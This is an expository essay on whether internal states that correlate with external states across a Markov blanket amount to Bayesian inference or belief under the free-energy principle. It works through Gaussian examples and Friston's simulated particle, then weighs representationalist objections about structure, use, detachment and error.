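# Whether internal states that mirror the world across a Markov blanket are inferring it

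## Markov blankets, steady states and Bayesian inference

The free-energy principle is a mathematical theory of systems that keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Its central claim is that one can describe any persisting system with a certain kind of statistical boundary as minimizing variational free energy, a quantity from Bayesian statistics, and so as inferring the state of the world outside. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. He and others have since extended it to cells, organisms and, in the widest versions, everything that lasts long enough to count as a thing.

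A living cell interacts with its surroundings only through its membrane, and a brain only through sensory receptors and muscles. Yet the chemistry inside the cell varies with conditions outside, and activity in the visual cortex varies with the scene in front of the eyes, so somebody who knew the inside well enough could work out a good deal about the outside. Free-energy theorists call this relation inference and say that the inside encodes beliefs. The width of a tree's rings also varies with past rainfall, but few people would say that the rings infer the weather. The dispute is over what, if anything, a system needs beyond covariation before "inference" and "belief" are the right words.

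### The boundary

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, if activity in the visual cortex depends on an object's position only through the light falling on the retina, an observer with a complete record of that light learns nothing more about the position by also examining the cortex.

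A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates a system's internal states from the external states. Once the blanket states are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for networks of random variables. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) writes the condition as p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b), where η stands for the external states, μ for the internal states and b for the blanket states.

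Internal and external states can correlate across a Markov blanket. Da Costa and colleagues give a Gaussian (bell-curve) example, with one number each for the external, blanket and internal states, in which the blanket condition holds exactly. Working out the covariances gives a correlation of one third between the internal and external states, which vanishes when the blanket state is held fixed. The average internal and external states change together because both depend on the blanket state. When it is 1, both averages are −0.5; when it is 2, both are −1.

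The talk of belief starts from this mirroring, which is a relation between averages. For a given blanket state b, the theory relates the expected internal state, μ(b), to the average external state by a function called the synchronization map. The system's actual internal state varies around μ(b). In the three-number example, the standard deviation around μ(b) is about 0.7, which is larger than the change in μ(b) when the blanket state goes from 0 to 1.

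Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, further divides the blanket into sensory and active states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which in turn influence external states. External states do not directly influence active states, and internal states do not directly influence sensory states. In his example of a cell, the sensory states are those of the membrane, and the active states are those of the actin filaments beneath it, which change the cell's shape. Friston argues that a candle flame has no blanket, because the flow of gas from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost as soon as it forms.

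### Noise and the steady state

Free-energy theorists model change over time by treating the outside, blanket and inside states together as a single point x in a space of possible states. At each instant, x moves by a flow f(x), which the system's laws determine for each point, plus a random kick. Nobody can predict a single path, but the probability of finding the system in each region changes smoothly, and in many systems it eventually stops changing. The system keeps moving even after these probabilities settle into a fixed distribution, called the steady-state density, p(x).

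Random kicks alone would spread those odds ever more widely. If the density stays put, the flow must be undoing the spread, and this constrains what the flow can look like. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, builds most of his argument on the resulting equation, given here for the simple case in which Γ and Q are constant:

f(x) = (Γ − Q) ∇ ln p(x)

The term ∇ ln p(x) is the slope of the log density, and it points toward more probable states. Γ is the strength of the random kicks (half their variance). The Γ part of the flow moves the system up the slope just fast enough to offset the spreading caused by the kicks. Q turns the slope sideways, so the Q part, called the solenoidal flow, carries the system around contours of equal probability without changing the density. If x is a single number with a bell-shaped density of variance v around zero, there is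 no sideways direction, and the flow reduces to −Γx/v, which pulls x toward zero like a spring. With more dimensions the system usually circles as it climbs, which Friston compares to walking up a winding mountain path.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) uses a cup of coffee to illustrate the difference between equilibrium and a nonequilibrium steady state. Once the cream has mixed evenly, the cup left alone is at equilibrium. If someone keeps stirring it in one direction, the cream stays evenly mixed but the liquid circulates, which takes a constant supply of energy. Organisms resemble the stirred cup because they must use energy to keep a fairly steady form. Brains may resemble it too. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that large-scale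 brain recordings show this sort of one-way circulation, and show more of it during cognitive tasks than at rest.

The flow climbs toward probable states because the density is whatever the flow and the noise jointly produce, so the equation does not support reading the climb as striving toward a goal. A bead on a spring, jostled by the surrounding fluid, climbs its own steady-state density in exactly the same sense. The theory also does not show that a given system has a steady state. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of the density is an axiom, and that the theory describes how a system behaves once it has one.

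Solenoidal flow also allows internal and external states to influence each other directly despite the blanket. Da Costa and colleagues add a circulation between inside and outside to their three-number example. The external state's rate of change then depends directly on the internal state, and vice versa, yet the density is unchanged and the blanket condition still holds at every moment. This is possible because conditional independence is a property of the probabilities and doesn't rule out direct influence between parts of the system.

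### Bayes' rule and free energy

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a bacterium's surroundings are rich in food 20 percent of the time and poor otherwise. Suppose also that one of its receptors is active 90 percent of the time in rich surroundings and 15 percent in poor ones. These figures define a generative model, a joint probability distribution over causes and the observations they produce.

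Now the receptor is active. The probability of "rich and active" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of "poor and active" is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. They sum to 0.30, the overall probability of an active receptor. Bayes' rule divides each by that total, which gives 0.6 for rich and 0.4 for poor. These two probabilities are the posterior, the distribution over the unknown state given the evidence.

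Suppose something assigns its own probabilities, q, to rich and poor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the posterior by averaging ln(q/posterior), weighted by q. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Variational free energy is this divergence plus a measure of how improbable the observation is, −ln 0.30, or 1.204.

| Probability that q gives to "rich" | KL divergence from the posterior | Free energy |
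|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ignores the receptor) | 0.335 | 1.539 |
| 0.6 (the posterior) | 0 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 (overconfident) | 0.226 | 1.430 |

The improbability of the observation is the same in every row, so the q with the lowest free energy is the posterior. The method is attractive because one can calculate the free energy in the last column without knowing the posterior, by averaging ln q minus the log of the joint probabilities 0.18 and 0.12. This is unnecessary with two hypotheses. With a realistic number of possible causes, as Millidge and colleagues explain, the total in Bayes' rule is usually too hard to compute, so statisticians lower the free energy step by step instead.

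The free-energy principle applies this machinery to physical systems by matching each of its terms to a physical counterpart. The steady-state density serves as the generative model, external states η are the hidden causes, and blanket states b are the evidence. Each internal state μ corresponds to a distribution q over external states, which is the belief it encodes. Free energy is then the KL divergence of q from the posterior p(η | b), plus −ln p(b, μ), which measures how improbable the system's own blanket and internal states are.

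In the statistician's version, free energy for a given observation can fall only if q improves. In the physical version, free energy depends on the internal state in two ways, through the q that the state fixes and through the state's own improbability, so it can also fall because the internal state has become more probable. The physical version also needs someone to pair internal states with beliefs, because the arithmetic for the bacterium doesn't settle which concentration of which protein stands for "0.6 rich". Millidge and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, go further and say that where q differs from the true posterior, it is the modeller's creation and not the system's.

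### Synchrony

Physicists call the kind of matching that occurs across a blanket generalized synchrony, in which the state of one coupled system is a function of the state of the other, even if the two look nothing alike. Friston and Frith (2015), in *A Duet for one*, trace the idea to Christiaan Huygens, who noticed that pendulum clocks synchronized through imperceptible movements of the beam they hung from. Identical synchronization is the special case in which the states match one to one and their fluctuations look almost the same. Friston and Frith simulate it with two songbirds, each trying to predict the song it hears, and offer the result as a simple model of communication.

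Each simulated bird has a model of how song arises and corrects that model against what it hears, because the programmers built it that way. The clocks have no such model and are connected only by a shared beam, yet an observer could predict either clock from the other just as well. Da Costa and colleagues describe the match between expected internal and expected external states as a form of generalized synchrony, which leaves open whether a cell is more like the birds or the clocks.

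### From the brain to every "thing"

This question hardly came up in the theory's early years, because the theory was about the brain and most people accept that brains infer things. As Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the early argument, an organism must keep its states within a narrow range to survive, which means keeping their entropy (their long-run spread) low. It cannot compute that entropy, but it can compute free energy, which is never smaller than the improbability of its sensations. On this account, the brain keeps the organism alive by minimizing free energy instead of entropy.

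Friston reversed this argument in 2013. He conceded that the older version, on which systems that fail to minimize free energy cannot exist, was somewhat tautological, and offered instead what he called a heuristic proof that any system with a blanket and stable long-run statistics will appear to minimize free energy. He also simulated a "primordial soup" of small units coupled by short-range forces, aiming to show that such a system can arise without anyone designing it. This made brains one instance among many. His 2019 monograph, a partly tongue-in-cheek attempt at a theory of every "thing", places this "Bayesian mechanics" alongside quantum, statistical and classical mechanics. Ramstead's encyclopedia entry *The Free Energy Principle* (2024) includes rocks, trees and societies among these things.

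These texts can be read as claiming either that systems look as if they infer or that they actually do. In the 2013 paper, internal states "appear" to infer. Friston, Da Costa and Parr write in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) that one can construe any such thing as performing "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". For Ramstead, things look to an external observer as if they carry information, or encode beliefs, about each other. But Friston also states in the monograph, without "appear", that internal states encode probabilistic beliefs about external ones.

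### Three things "inference" can mean

Part of the trouble is that "inference" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that, for each blanket state, the expected internal state corresponds to a particular distribution over external states. The three-number example has this property. One can prove or refute the claim from the steady-state density alone, without considering how the system changes over time.

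A stronger claim is that the system's changes follow Bayes' rule. If the bacterium's surroundings stay the same and its receptor is active again at a second, independent reading, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9. An internal state that depends only on the current reading would stand for 0.6 both times. It would exactly match the posterior given the current reading alone, but ignore the evidence from the first reading.

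Most people take the word "belief" to imply that the system represents its surroundings as being a certain way. Philosophers disagree about what this takes, but it is not the same as obeying Bayes' rule. If a clerk calculates the bacterium's posterior after each reading and writes it on a sheet of paper, the figures change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but hardly anyone would say the paper has beliefs about food. People violate Bayes' rule when they neglect base rates and cling to first impressions, but nobody concludes that they lack beliefs.

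## The case that internal states encode beliefs

Free-energy theorists start from the correspondence between average internal and average external states, and try to show that it already meets a statistician's requirements for a belief. Da Costa and colleagues give a careful version of the argument for systems whose steady-state density is Gaussian. If such a system has a blanket and its average internal state varies enough with the blanket, a fixed rule pairs each internal state with a probability distribution over external states, and the average internal state always gets the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes. This holds regardless of what the system is made of, what it evolved to do or who designed it.

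### Building the map

Each blanket state b has an expected internal state, μ(b), and an expected external state, η(b). In vision, b might be a pattern of light on the retina together with the direction of gaze. Then μ(b) is the activity in the visual cortex that usually accompanies such a pattern, and η(b) is the scene that usually produces it.

Both functions take a blanket state as input, so neither maps internal states to external states. Da Costa and colleagues build such a map by inverting the second function and then applying the first. They start with an internal state, find the blanket state b for which it is the average internal state μ(b), and look up the average external state η(b). The resulting synchronization map, σ, satisfies σ(μ(b)) = η(b). When several blanket states share the same average internal state, σ is well defined only if they also share the same average external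 state.

An ice-cream seller could use the same method to estimate the crowd at a swimming pool she never visits. She finds the temperature at which her average sales equal today's, then looks up the pool's average attendance at that temperature. This works even if sales and attendance don't affect each other, because both depend on the temperature.

For Gaussian densities centred on zero, both averages are straight-line functions of b. If the external, blanket and internal states are single numbers, the slope of each line is the covariance with b divided by the variance of b. The variance of b cancels when one function undoes the other, which leaves

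σ(μ) = [cov(η, b) / cov(μ, b)] μ

### The three-number example

Da Costa and colleagues specify their three-number example by its precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a Gaussian, a zero in the precision matrix means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. With the variables in the order η, b, μ, the rows of the two matrices are:

- Precision: (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2)
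- Covariance: one quarter of (3, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2), (1, −2, 3)

The zeros between η and μ in the precision matrix are the blanket condition.

The blanket state b has variance 1, and its covariance with each of the other two states is −1/2. So, given b, the average external state is η(b) = −b/2 and the average internal state is μ(b) = −b/2. For example, an internal state of −1 is the average when b is 2, and the average external state is then also −1. The same holds for any internal state, so σ is the identity, σ(μ) = μ.

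The internal state matches the external state on average here only because the example is symmetric. Measuring the internal state in units half as large would double every internal value, and σ would become "divide by two". The argument would still hold, because it requires a function from internal to external states, and the two don't have to resemble each other.

Knowing b also narrows down the external state, reducing its variance from 3/4 to 1/2. So when b is 2, the posterior over external states is a bell curve centred on −1 with variance 1/2.

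### From an estimate to a belief

So far each internal state corresponds to a single external value. For the expected internal state, that value is the most probable external state given the blanket (the maximum a posteriori estimate), because a bell curve peaks at its mean. But a Bayesian belief is a whole distribution, so it includes the uncertainty that a single estimate leaves out.

Da Costa and colleagues therefore define the encoded belief, q, as a Gaussian whose mean is σ(μ) and whose covariance is that of the true posterior. The main result follows directly from this definition. If the internal state is at its expected value for b, the mean of q is σ(μ(b)), which equals η(b), the mean of the posterior. The covariances are equal by definition, and both distributions are Gaussian, so q is the same distribution as the posterior.

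At any other internal state, the mean of q differs from the posterior mean. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is then half the squared gap between the two means, divided by the posterior variance. In the example, this divergence is (μ + b/2)². Neuroscientists call this quantity a precision-weighted prediction error. It is central to predictive coding, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the mismatch to correct itself. Markov blanket theorists cite the shared formula as a link between their general result and work on real brains.

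Free energy adds a term for how improbable the system's own states are, −ln p(b, μ). In the example, this term is (μ + b/2)² + b²/2 plus a constant. The table gives the sums for b = 2, without the constant.

| Internal state μ | Mean of the encoded belief | KL divergence from the posterior | Improbability of b and μ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 (the expected state) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
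| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Both terms are lowest in the same row. The divergence is zero at the expected internal state because the theorists chose q to make it zero there. The improbability is lowest there because, for a given b, the internal state follows a bell curve, whose mean is its most probable value. So the expected internal state minimizes free energy without anything in the system having to search for the minimum.

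I think this is more than a trick of definition, because the theorists choose σ and one covariance matrix only once, and those two choices give the right posterior for every blanket state. No choice would work if the average external state changed with the blanket state while the average internal state did not. An outside statistician who examined every internal and blanket state also could not improve on the belief that the expected internal state encodes, because the blanket condition makes p(η | b, μ) equal to p(η | b).

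The exact match depends on the Gaussian assumption. For other smooth densities, Da Costa and colleagues propose fitting a Gaussian around a peak, which makes the inference approximate. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* describes two ways to define the belief. Defining it as the posterior makes the inference exact, but nobody can then say how internal states encode it. Choosing a particular form, such as a Gaussian, makes the encoding explicit but no longer guarantees an exact match.

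Theorists have also revised the definition of the boundary that the argument starts from. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, writes that the boundary is now properly defined as a Markov blanket over paths, meaning whole stretches of a system's history, rather than over states at a single moment. He adds that a system with a blanket over paths often has one over states too. It is still a conjecture, with partial proofs, that this holds generally in large, nonlinear systems.

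### Friston's deflationary account

Friston had stated a more general version of the result in his 2019 monograph, as a lemma that one can cast the internal states of such a system as performing approximate Bayesian inference. A few pages later he plays it down, writing that he is only noting that at steady state every blanket state must have a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. Anyone who knows the mapping between the two can use the internal state to learn about the external one, and the rest follows from Bayes' rule.

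Friston also asks whether the lemma turns every system with a blanket into a little statistician. He answers yes in one respect and no in several others. Unlike a human statistician, the internal states of a physical system don't choose a generative model, decide what form the posterior will take and then minimize free energy. Nothing inside the system represents the steady-state density that serves as its model, so Friston prefers to say that an agent is a model of its world, not that it has one. Nothing inside represents the uncertainty of the belief either. In the three-number example, the variance is 1/2 for every internal state, so an observer has to work it out from the density.

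A particle never has the wrong model, because its model is the density that governs how its sensations arise. There are therefore no rival hypotheses to compare. Friston concludes that any such particle will look "as if" it is performing Bayesian inference, without the model selection that human statisticians go through.

This deflationary sense of "belief" makes the position hard to attack, because a critic who grants the blanket, the steady state and the map has already granted that internal states encode beliefs in Friston's sense. But the word "belief" then adds nothing to those three assumptions, so someone who thinks a belief is more than this has been given no reason to change their mind.

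### Action as control

In the example, the blanket contributes b²/2 to free energy whatever the internal state is. A system can reduce that part only by changing the blanket, which it does through its active states.

Da Costa and colleagues split the blanket states b into sensory states s and active states a, and ask what the expected active and internal states are for a given s. As before, these expected states together minimize free energy. For a Gaussian density, this means minimizing a weighted squared distance of s, a and the internal states μ from their long-run averages. Engineers design controllers in the same way, by choosing the action that minimizes a weighted penalty for being away from a set point.

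Suppose that s and a are related as b and μ are in the three-number example, so that the expected active state is −s/2. A sensory reading 2 above normal then comes, on average, with an action 1 below normal, and an observer would naturally describe this as the system correcting a disturbance. When Da Costa and colleagues simulate a system that starts from an improbable sensory state, its sensory and active states return toward their averages in shrinking oscillations, with the active state slightly behind. The plot looks much like the response of a simple engineered controller.

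They extend the result to proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, in which a device responds to an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They say more than 90 percent of engineered controllers use this scheme or a version without the rate of change. If the sensory signal is the output of a suitable chain of variables that includes these quantities, the expected active and internal states control each of them. The strength of each response, which an engineer would have to tune, follows from the statistics of the system.

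The set point is the system's average state. The theorists interpret the steady state as the system's preferences or goal, so a preference in this sense is whatever the system does most. For Friston, the steady-state density both explains how sensations arise and specifies the states that the particle appears to aspire to.

The minimization also doesn't show that a system's actions oppose disturbances. If the sign of the relation between s and a is reversed, the expected active state becomes +s/2, so the action goes the same way as the disturbance. It still minimizes the weighted distance, because the weights come from the same covariances and change sign too. Showing that actions oppose disturbances requires looking at how the system moves. The simulation does that for one case, but the theorem about averages does not do it in general.

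### A simulated particle

In the Gaussian case, the theorists calculate the map σ from a density they already know. For a messier system, they have to estimate σ from observations. Friston did this in 2019 with a simulated soup of macromolecules, where a small rod-like particle had formed with internal, sensory and active parts. The molecules have electrochemical states as well as positions and velocities. Friston wanted to find out whether the electrochemical states inside the particle encode the motion of the molecules outside.

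He first approximated μ(b) and η(b). For each moment, he averaged the internal states and the external states separately over the recording, giving most weight to moments when the blanket was in a similar configuration. He then searched for the pattern of internal activity and the pattern of external motion that correlated most strongly with each other. The motion he found resembled a swirl of fluid around the particle. Finally, he estimated the synchronization map by fitting a fifth-order polynomial curve from the internal pattern to the external one.

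Using the map, Friston could read a belief about the outside motion from the particle's internal chemistry, as a best guess with a 90 percent interval around it. The real motion stayed inside that interval for almost all of the 512 seconds. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* presents the same result as its main illustration of inference in a simple system.

This is probably the most persuasive part of the case. Unlike the simulated songbirds, the particle had no inference procedure programmed into it. Its molecules follow their equations of motion, yet the inside carries a good deal of information about the outside. The swirl wasn't a lucky find, since it was the first of 24 pairs of patterns and many of the others also had very high correlations.

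There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers, though. Searching many variables for the most strongly correlated patterns tends to produce high correlations. It's unclear whether Friston tested the map on data he hadn't used to fit it, because he says the averages come from the "penultimate" 512 seconds and the plot covers the last 512, but he also calls the two plots the same information. And the motion should leave a well-calibrated 90 percent interval about a tenth of the time, so if it almost never does, the encoded beliefs are somewhat less confident than they should be.

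He also averaged the internal activity around the six moments when the outside motion was strongest. The resulting curve resembles the electrical response of a human brain to a flickering chequerboard, but he had rescaled its timing to match the human data, so the resemblance is weak evidence. The comparison still helps explain why the theorists are comfortable with a result that holds only for averages, because neuroscientists usually average over many repetitions before they say that a brain response encodes a stimulus.

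### What "as if" means to its proponents

Nearly every statement of the result includes "as if" or "appears to". Friston uses "as if" to mark a mathematical equivalence that can be interpreted in more than one way, though readers may take it as a hedge, as in "a sunflower turns as if it wanted the light". He explains this in *The Physics of 'As If'*, where he replies to the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who argued in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that we can describe the brain as performing probabilistic inference only by idealizing it.

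Friston thinks one can describe the activity of whole populations of neurons, without approximation, as inference under a generative model. He compares this to describing the moon. An astronomer who wants to predict its orbit can treat it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, though someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He says the simpler description is exact at the scale of orbits.

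In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts that an exact description is available at a suitable scale, but says it is exact only for an idealized model. The moon, for example, moves exactly like a sphere only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the principle to Galileo's claim that a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track will reach the same height on the other. This is exactly true without friction or air resistance, but no real ball does it. Kirchhoff does not mean this as a criticism of the theory.

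They disagree less than it first appears. If a system has an exact blanket, a Gaussian steady state and a synchronization map, the encoded belief exactly equals the posterior, as in the three-number example. Whether any brain meets these conditions is an empirical question, as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge. They describe how to test this by recording an organism's internal states, its surroundings and the interface between them over time, then checking for conditional independence and, after that, for a synchronization map. In 2021 they listed applying the theory to such data as an outstanding challenge.

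In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. A physicist can work out the path of a thrown ball from the forces on it at each instant, or by finding the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary. Both methods give the same path, and nobody concludes that the ball compares alternatives before it moves. On their view, the free-energy principle, like the principle of least action, is not falsifiable as mathematics. It yields a testable theory only when someone commits to a particular generative model for a particular creature and simulates what the creature would do.

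I find this comparison more helpful than the moon, partly because it shows a limit of the argument. If the mechanical and inferential descriptions agree exactly, that gives no reason to think the inferential one is what is really happening. Many people who use the theory accept this. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026), for example, calls the principle a "descriptive equivalence". Others omit this qualification. In their review of brain physics, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues summarize the principle as holding that cognition works by attempting to encode the most probable external state in the internal state, but nothing in the proof corresponds to attempting.

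### Probabilities of things and probabilities about things

If the two descriptions are equivalent, what does the language of belief add? *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) answers by distinguishing the probability distribution *of* a thing from a probability distribution *about* a thing.

The three-number example contains both kinds of distribution. When b is 2, the internal state has a distribution with mean −1 and variance 1/2, which describes where an observer should expect to find it. An internal state of −1 also encodes a distribution with mean −1 and variance 1/2, but over the external state. The two curves have the same shape only because the example is symmetric. Ordinary statistical physics uses distributions of the first kind for gases and magnets. The second kind exists only relative to a map from internal to external states, which the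 theorists get from the blanket.

Each kind has its own measure of distance, which Friston, Wiese and Hobson call an information geometry. The intrinsic geometry measures how far the distribution of internal states has moved as the system evolves, and the extrinsic geometry measures how far apart two encoded beliefs are. If the internal state in the example goes from −1 to 0, the mean of the belief shifts by 1. The belief's standard deviation is about 0.71, so the extrinsic distance is about 1.41 standard deviations. If the beliefs were sharper, with a variance of 1/8, the same shift would cover twice the distance. The two measures differ most clearly at steady state. The distribution of internal states has then stopped changing, so the intrinsic distance stops growing, but the encoded belief still changes whenever the internal state does.

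This gives a precise sense in which internal states are about something. Friston, Wiese and Hobson think it makes perfect sense to say that a bacterium has Bayesian beliefs about the fluid around it. They add that these beliefs are not propositional, so the bacterium does not believe *that* there is sugar nearby. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) use "belief" and "probability density" interchangeably and set aside the everyday sense in which a belief has content that could be true or false. They also deny that the free energy principle is a metaphysical statement about what things are.

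The theory's proponents do not think that the mathematics settles whether a system has a mind. Friston, Wiese and Hobson point out that one could ascribe to a lectern the belief that the best way to persist is to do nothing, and that this would not give the lectern a belief. They write that the extrinsic geometry means only that one *can* map internal states to distributions over external ones. They distinguish three kinds of system: those that merely behave as if they computed with probabilistic beliefs, those that we understand better by treating them as computing, and those that we can usefully describe as representing the world. On their account, placing a system in the third group requires ascribing content to its internal states, and the map alone does not supply a reason to do that.

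## The case that representation needs structure, use and the possibility of error

If a map from internal to external states is no reason to credit a system with content, the reason has to come from something else. Philosophers who accept internal representations usually look for it in what the states do. In 2007, William Ramsey challenged anyone who calls an inner state a representation to show that its job in the system is to stand in for something else. He thought that many states scientists call representations fail this test. For example, cells in a frog's visual system respond to bugs and so lead the frog to snap its tongue. The cells covary with bugs, but for Ramsey they are only a link in the causal chain from bug to tongue. A fuel gauge covaries with the fuel in the tank in much the same way, but a driver consults it to find out how much fuel is left.

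In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, Gładziejewski (2015) tries to meet this challenge for predictive coding. He starts with an uncontroversial representation, a street map, and looks for its features in the model of the world that a predictive brain is supposed to contain. A street map shares structure with the streets, guides its user's actions, works when the streets are out of sight, and can be wrong in ways its user can discover. He requires all four features together because things that aren't representations can have some of them. For example, a key has to match the structure of its lock, but nobody thinks it represents the lock.

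His argument concerns brains that work by prediction, and doesn't automatically apply to every system with a Markov blanket. The synchronization map meets some of his conditions better than others.

### Structure

Gładziejewski calls two systems structurally similar if at least some parts of one pair off with parts of the other and stand in corresponding relations. For example, if one point on a street map lies between two others, the building it stands for lies between the other two buildings. The brain's model has variables for hidden causes, such as tigers, and he thinks these resemble the world in three non-spatial respects: which sensations each cause tends to produce, how the causes affect each other over time, and how common each cause is.

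The synchronization map preserves some structure. In the three-number example, where σ is the identity, it preserves the order and spacing of the internal states. But a thermometer's column also preserves the order and spacing of temperatures, and nothing in it corresponds to what causes what. A system with many internal variables could preserve much more structure, and the simulated particle, with its many pairs of matching patterns, probably does.

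The free-energy principle has a complete model of causes, the steady-state density, which includes the likelihoods and prior probabilities that Gładziejewski asks for. But the density describes the particle and its surroundings together, and Friston accepts that nothing inside the particle represents it. Its perfect fit to the world is uninformative, because the density is the world's own statistics.

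Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston drew a related distinction in 2019, according to *Modelling ourselves* (Pezzulo and Sims, 2021). They denied that the generative model is a structural representation, but thought that the encoded belief q has the right properties to be one, because q must share structure with the environment to help guide action.

### Use

A street map's resemblance to the streets matters because the map's user depends on it to reach the right place. The ice-cream seller's sales correspond to attendance at the pool whether or not she uses that correspondence. If she starts using her sales to decide whether to send a cart to the pool, her profits depend on the correspondence, and it is much more natural to say that the sales figures represent the crowd.

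Gładziejewski thinks predictive brains pass this test. Someone who mistakes a live tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it will soon have sensations she did not predict. A false hypothesis can work once by luck, but over many encounters a more accurate model produces smaller prediction errors. In the version of predictive coding he considers, an organism stays out of situations that would kill it by keeping these errors small.

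Internal states also influence action in the free-energy principle, but the principle has no separate standard for whether the action succeeds. It equates a system's preferences with what the system does most. If damage breaks the correspondence between inside and outside, and the system settles into a new steady state, its new average counts as its new preference, so by this standard nothing has gone wrong. Biologists have a better standard for a bacterium, which can fail by starving, but nobody has one for a pair of pendulum clocks, even though the clocks also synchronize.

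### Absence

A driver with satellite navigation can prepare for a turn before she sees it. Gładziejewski calls this partial detachment, and contrasts it with the complete detachment of someone in Europe studying a map of Tokyo. He is confident that generative models have partial detachment, since they constantly predict sensations that haven't arrived. He is more tentative about complete detachment, though he cites evidence that brain areas for perception are also active during mental imagery, and a proposal that dreaming brains run their models without sensory input.

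This condition is a problem for the synchronization map, which ties each belief to the present blanket state. Suppose a woman looks at a white wall and imagines a tiger. The expected internal state for that blanket state is an average over all the times she looks at the wall. She is usually thinking about something else, so the tiger nearly disappears from the average. One could instead apply the map to her actual brain state. But if that state resembles the one a real tiger produces, it encodes the belief that a tiger is probably there now, which she does not believe.

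Planning raises the same difficulty. Pezzulo and Sims describe simulated agents, based on the free-energy principle, that plan by running their generative models forward through several possible sequences of actions without acting or receiving any input. The agent scores each sequence by its expected free energy, which reflects how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones and how much uncertainty would remain. During planning, the agent's model supplies the observations that would normally come from the environment, so the agent is no longer coupled to what it is thinking about. Pezzulo and Sims point out that two pendulums can synchronize but can't select which pendulum to synchronize with.

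Some enactivists, who deny that basic cognition has content, respond that planning merely reuses perceptual and motor abilities, and that reuse can't create content. Pezzulo and Sims reply that a process can acquire a new function, as when a perceptual process later serves as a memory. Either way, planning needs more than a Markov blanket and a map. Friston treats planning separately from his lemma about inference, and says it depends on "deep" generative models.

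### Error

Gładziejewski finds two kinds of error in predictive brains, both of which also occur when people use maps. Someone can get lost in New York because her map is badly out of date, or because she thinks she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn, even though her map is accurate. Similarly, a brain has a mistaken model if the model does not distinguish tigers from plush toys. A brain with a good model, one that can tell them apart, may still misapply it and take a tiger for a toy because the sensory signal is poor.

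The synchronization map allows something like the second error, because the actual internal state varies around its expected value. In the three-number example, the resulting divergence from the posterior averages 1/2.

In the version of the example without solenoidal flow, the system corrects these errors in a sense, because its internal state drifts back toward its expected value at a rate proportional to its distance from it. But a bead on a spring returns to its resting point in the same way. For Gładziejewski, error correction also involves a signal that reflects how inaccurate the system's predictions are and leads the system to revise either its current hypothesis or the model itself.

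A belief can also be wrong through no fault of the believer. If the blanket state is 2 and the internal state is exactly at its expected value of −1, the external state may still be 0, because the posterior has some spread. Similarly, a good weather forecaster will sometimes give rain a 20 percent chance on a day when it rains.

An internal state cannot be wrong in the way an outdated street map is, however, because the theorists compute both the mean and the variance of the belief from the true steady-state density. Suppose the surroundings change so that a blanket state of 2 goes with an average external state of +1 instead of −1, while nothing changes inside. Once the statistics have settled, the covariance between external and blanket states has the opposite sign, and the synchronization map becomes σ(μ) = −μ. An internal state of −1, which used to encode a belief centred on −1, now encodes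 one centred on +1. The belief is again correct because the theorists derive the map from the new statistics.

Friston accepts that this kind of inference is "always using the true model", and presents this as an advantage over human statisticians, who can choose a bad model. A representationalist will see it as a defect, because the ability to get the world wrong is a large part of what distinguishes representing it from merely being affected by it.

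Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, propose two measures of error. The first, which is available to the system itself, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its approximate belief and the posterior that follows from its own generative model. The second is objective and depends on whether the representation corresponds to the facts. A system with a false model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. When the generative model is the steady-state density, its posterior is the true one, so a system that does well on the first measure can miss the facts only by chance. Kirchhoff and Robertson, as summarized by Pezzulo and Sims, object to the first measure for a different reason. They argue that over several time steps this sort of divergence measures covariance, which representationalists already agree is not enough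 for content.

A defender of the free-energy principle could restore the missing kind of error by letting history fix the content. An internal state would keep the meaning it had in the steady state in which the system evolved or learned, even after its surroundings change. A bacterium that evolved where a certain molecule reliably accompanied food would then be mistaken in a laboratory dish that contains the molecule but no food. Gładziejewski notes that his own account of error has something in common with theories that tie content to biological function. But if history fixes content, the blanket and the present density no longer determine what a state means, and the defender has to say which past steady state sets the standard and why.

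### A formal theory of content

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito replied in 2020 that the free-energy principle itself supplies a formal semantics. A formal semantics for a language is a set of rules that gives each sentence its truth conditions. Here, the rule pairs internal states with the beliefs they encode.

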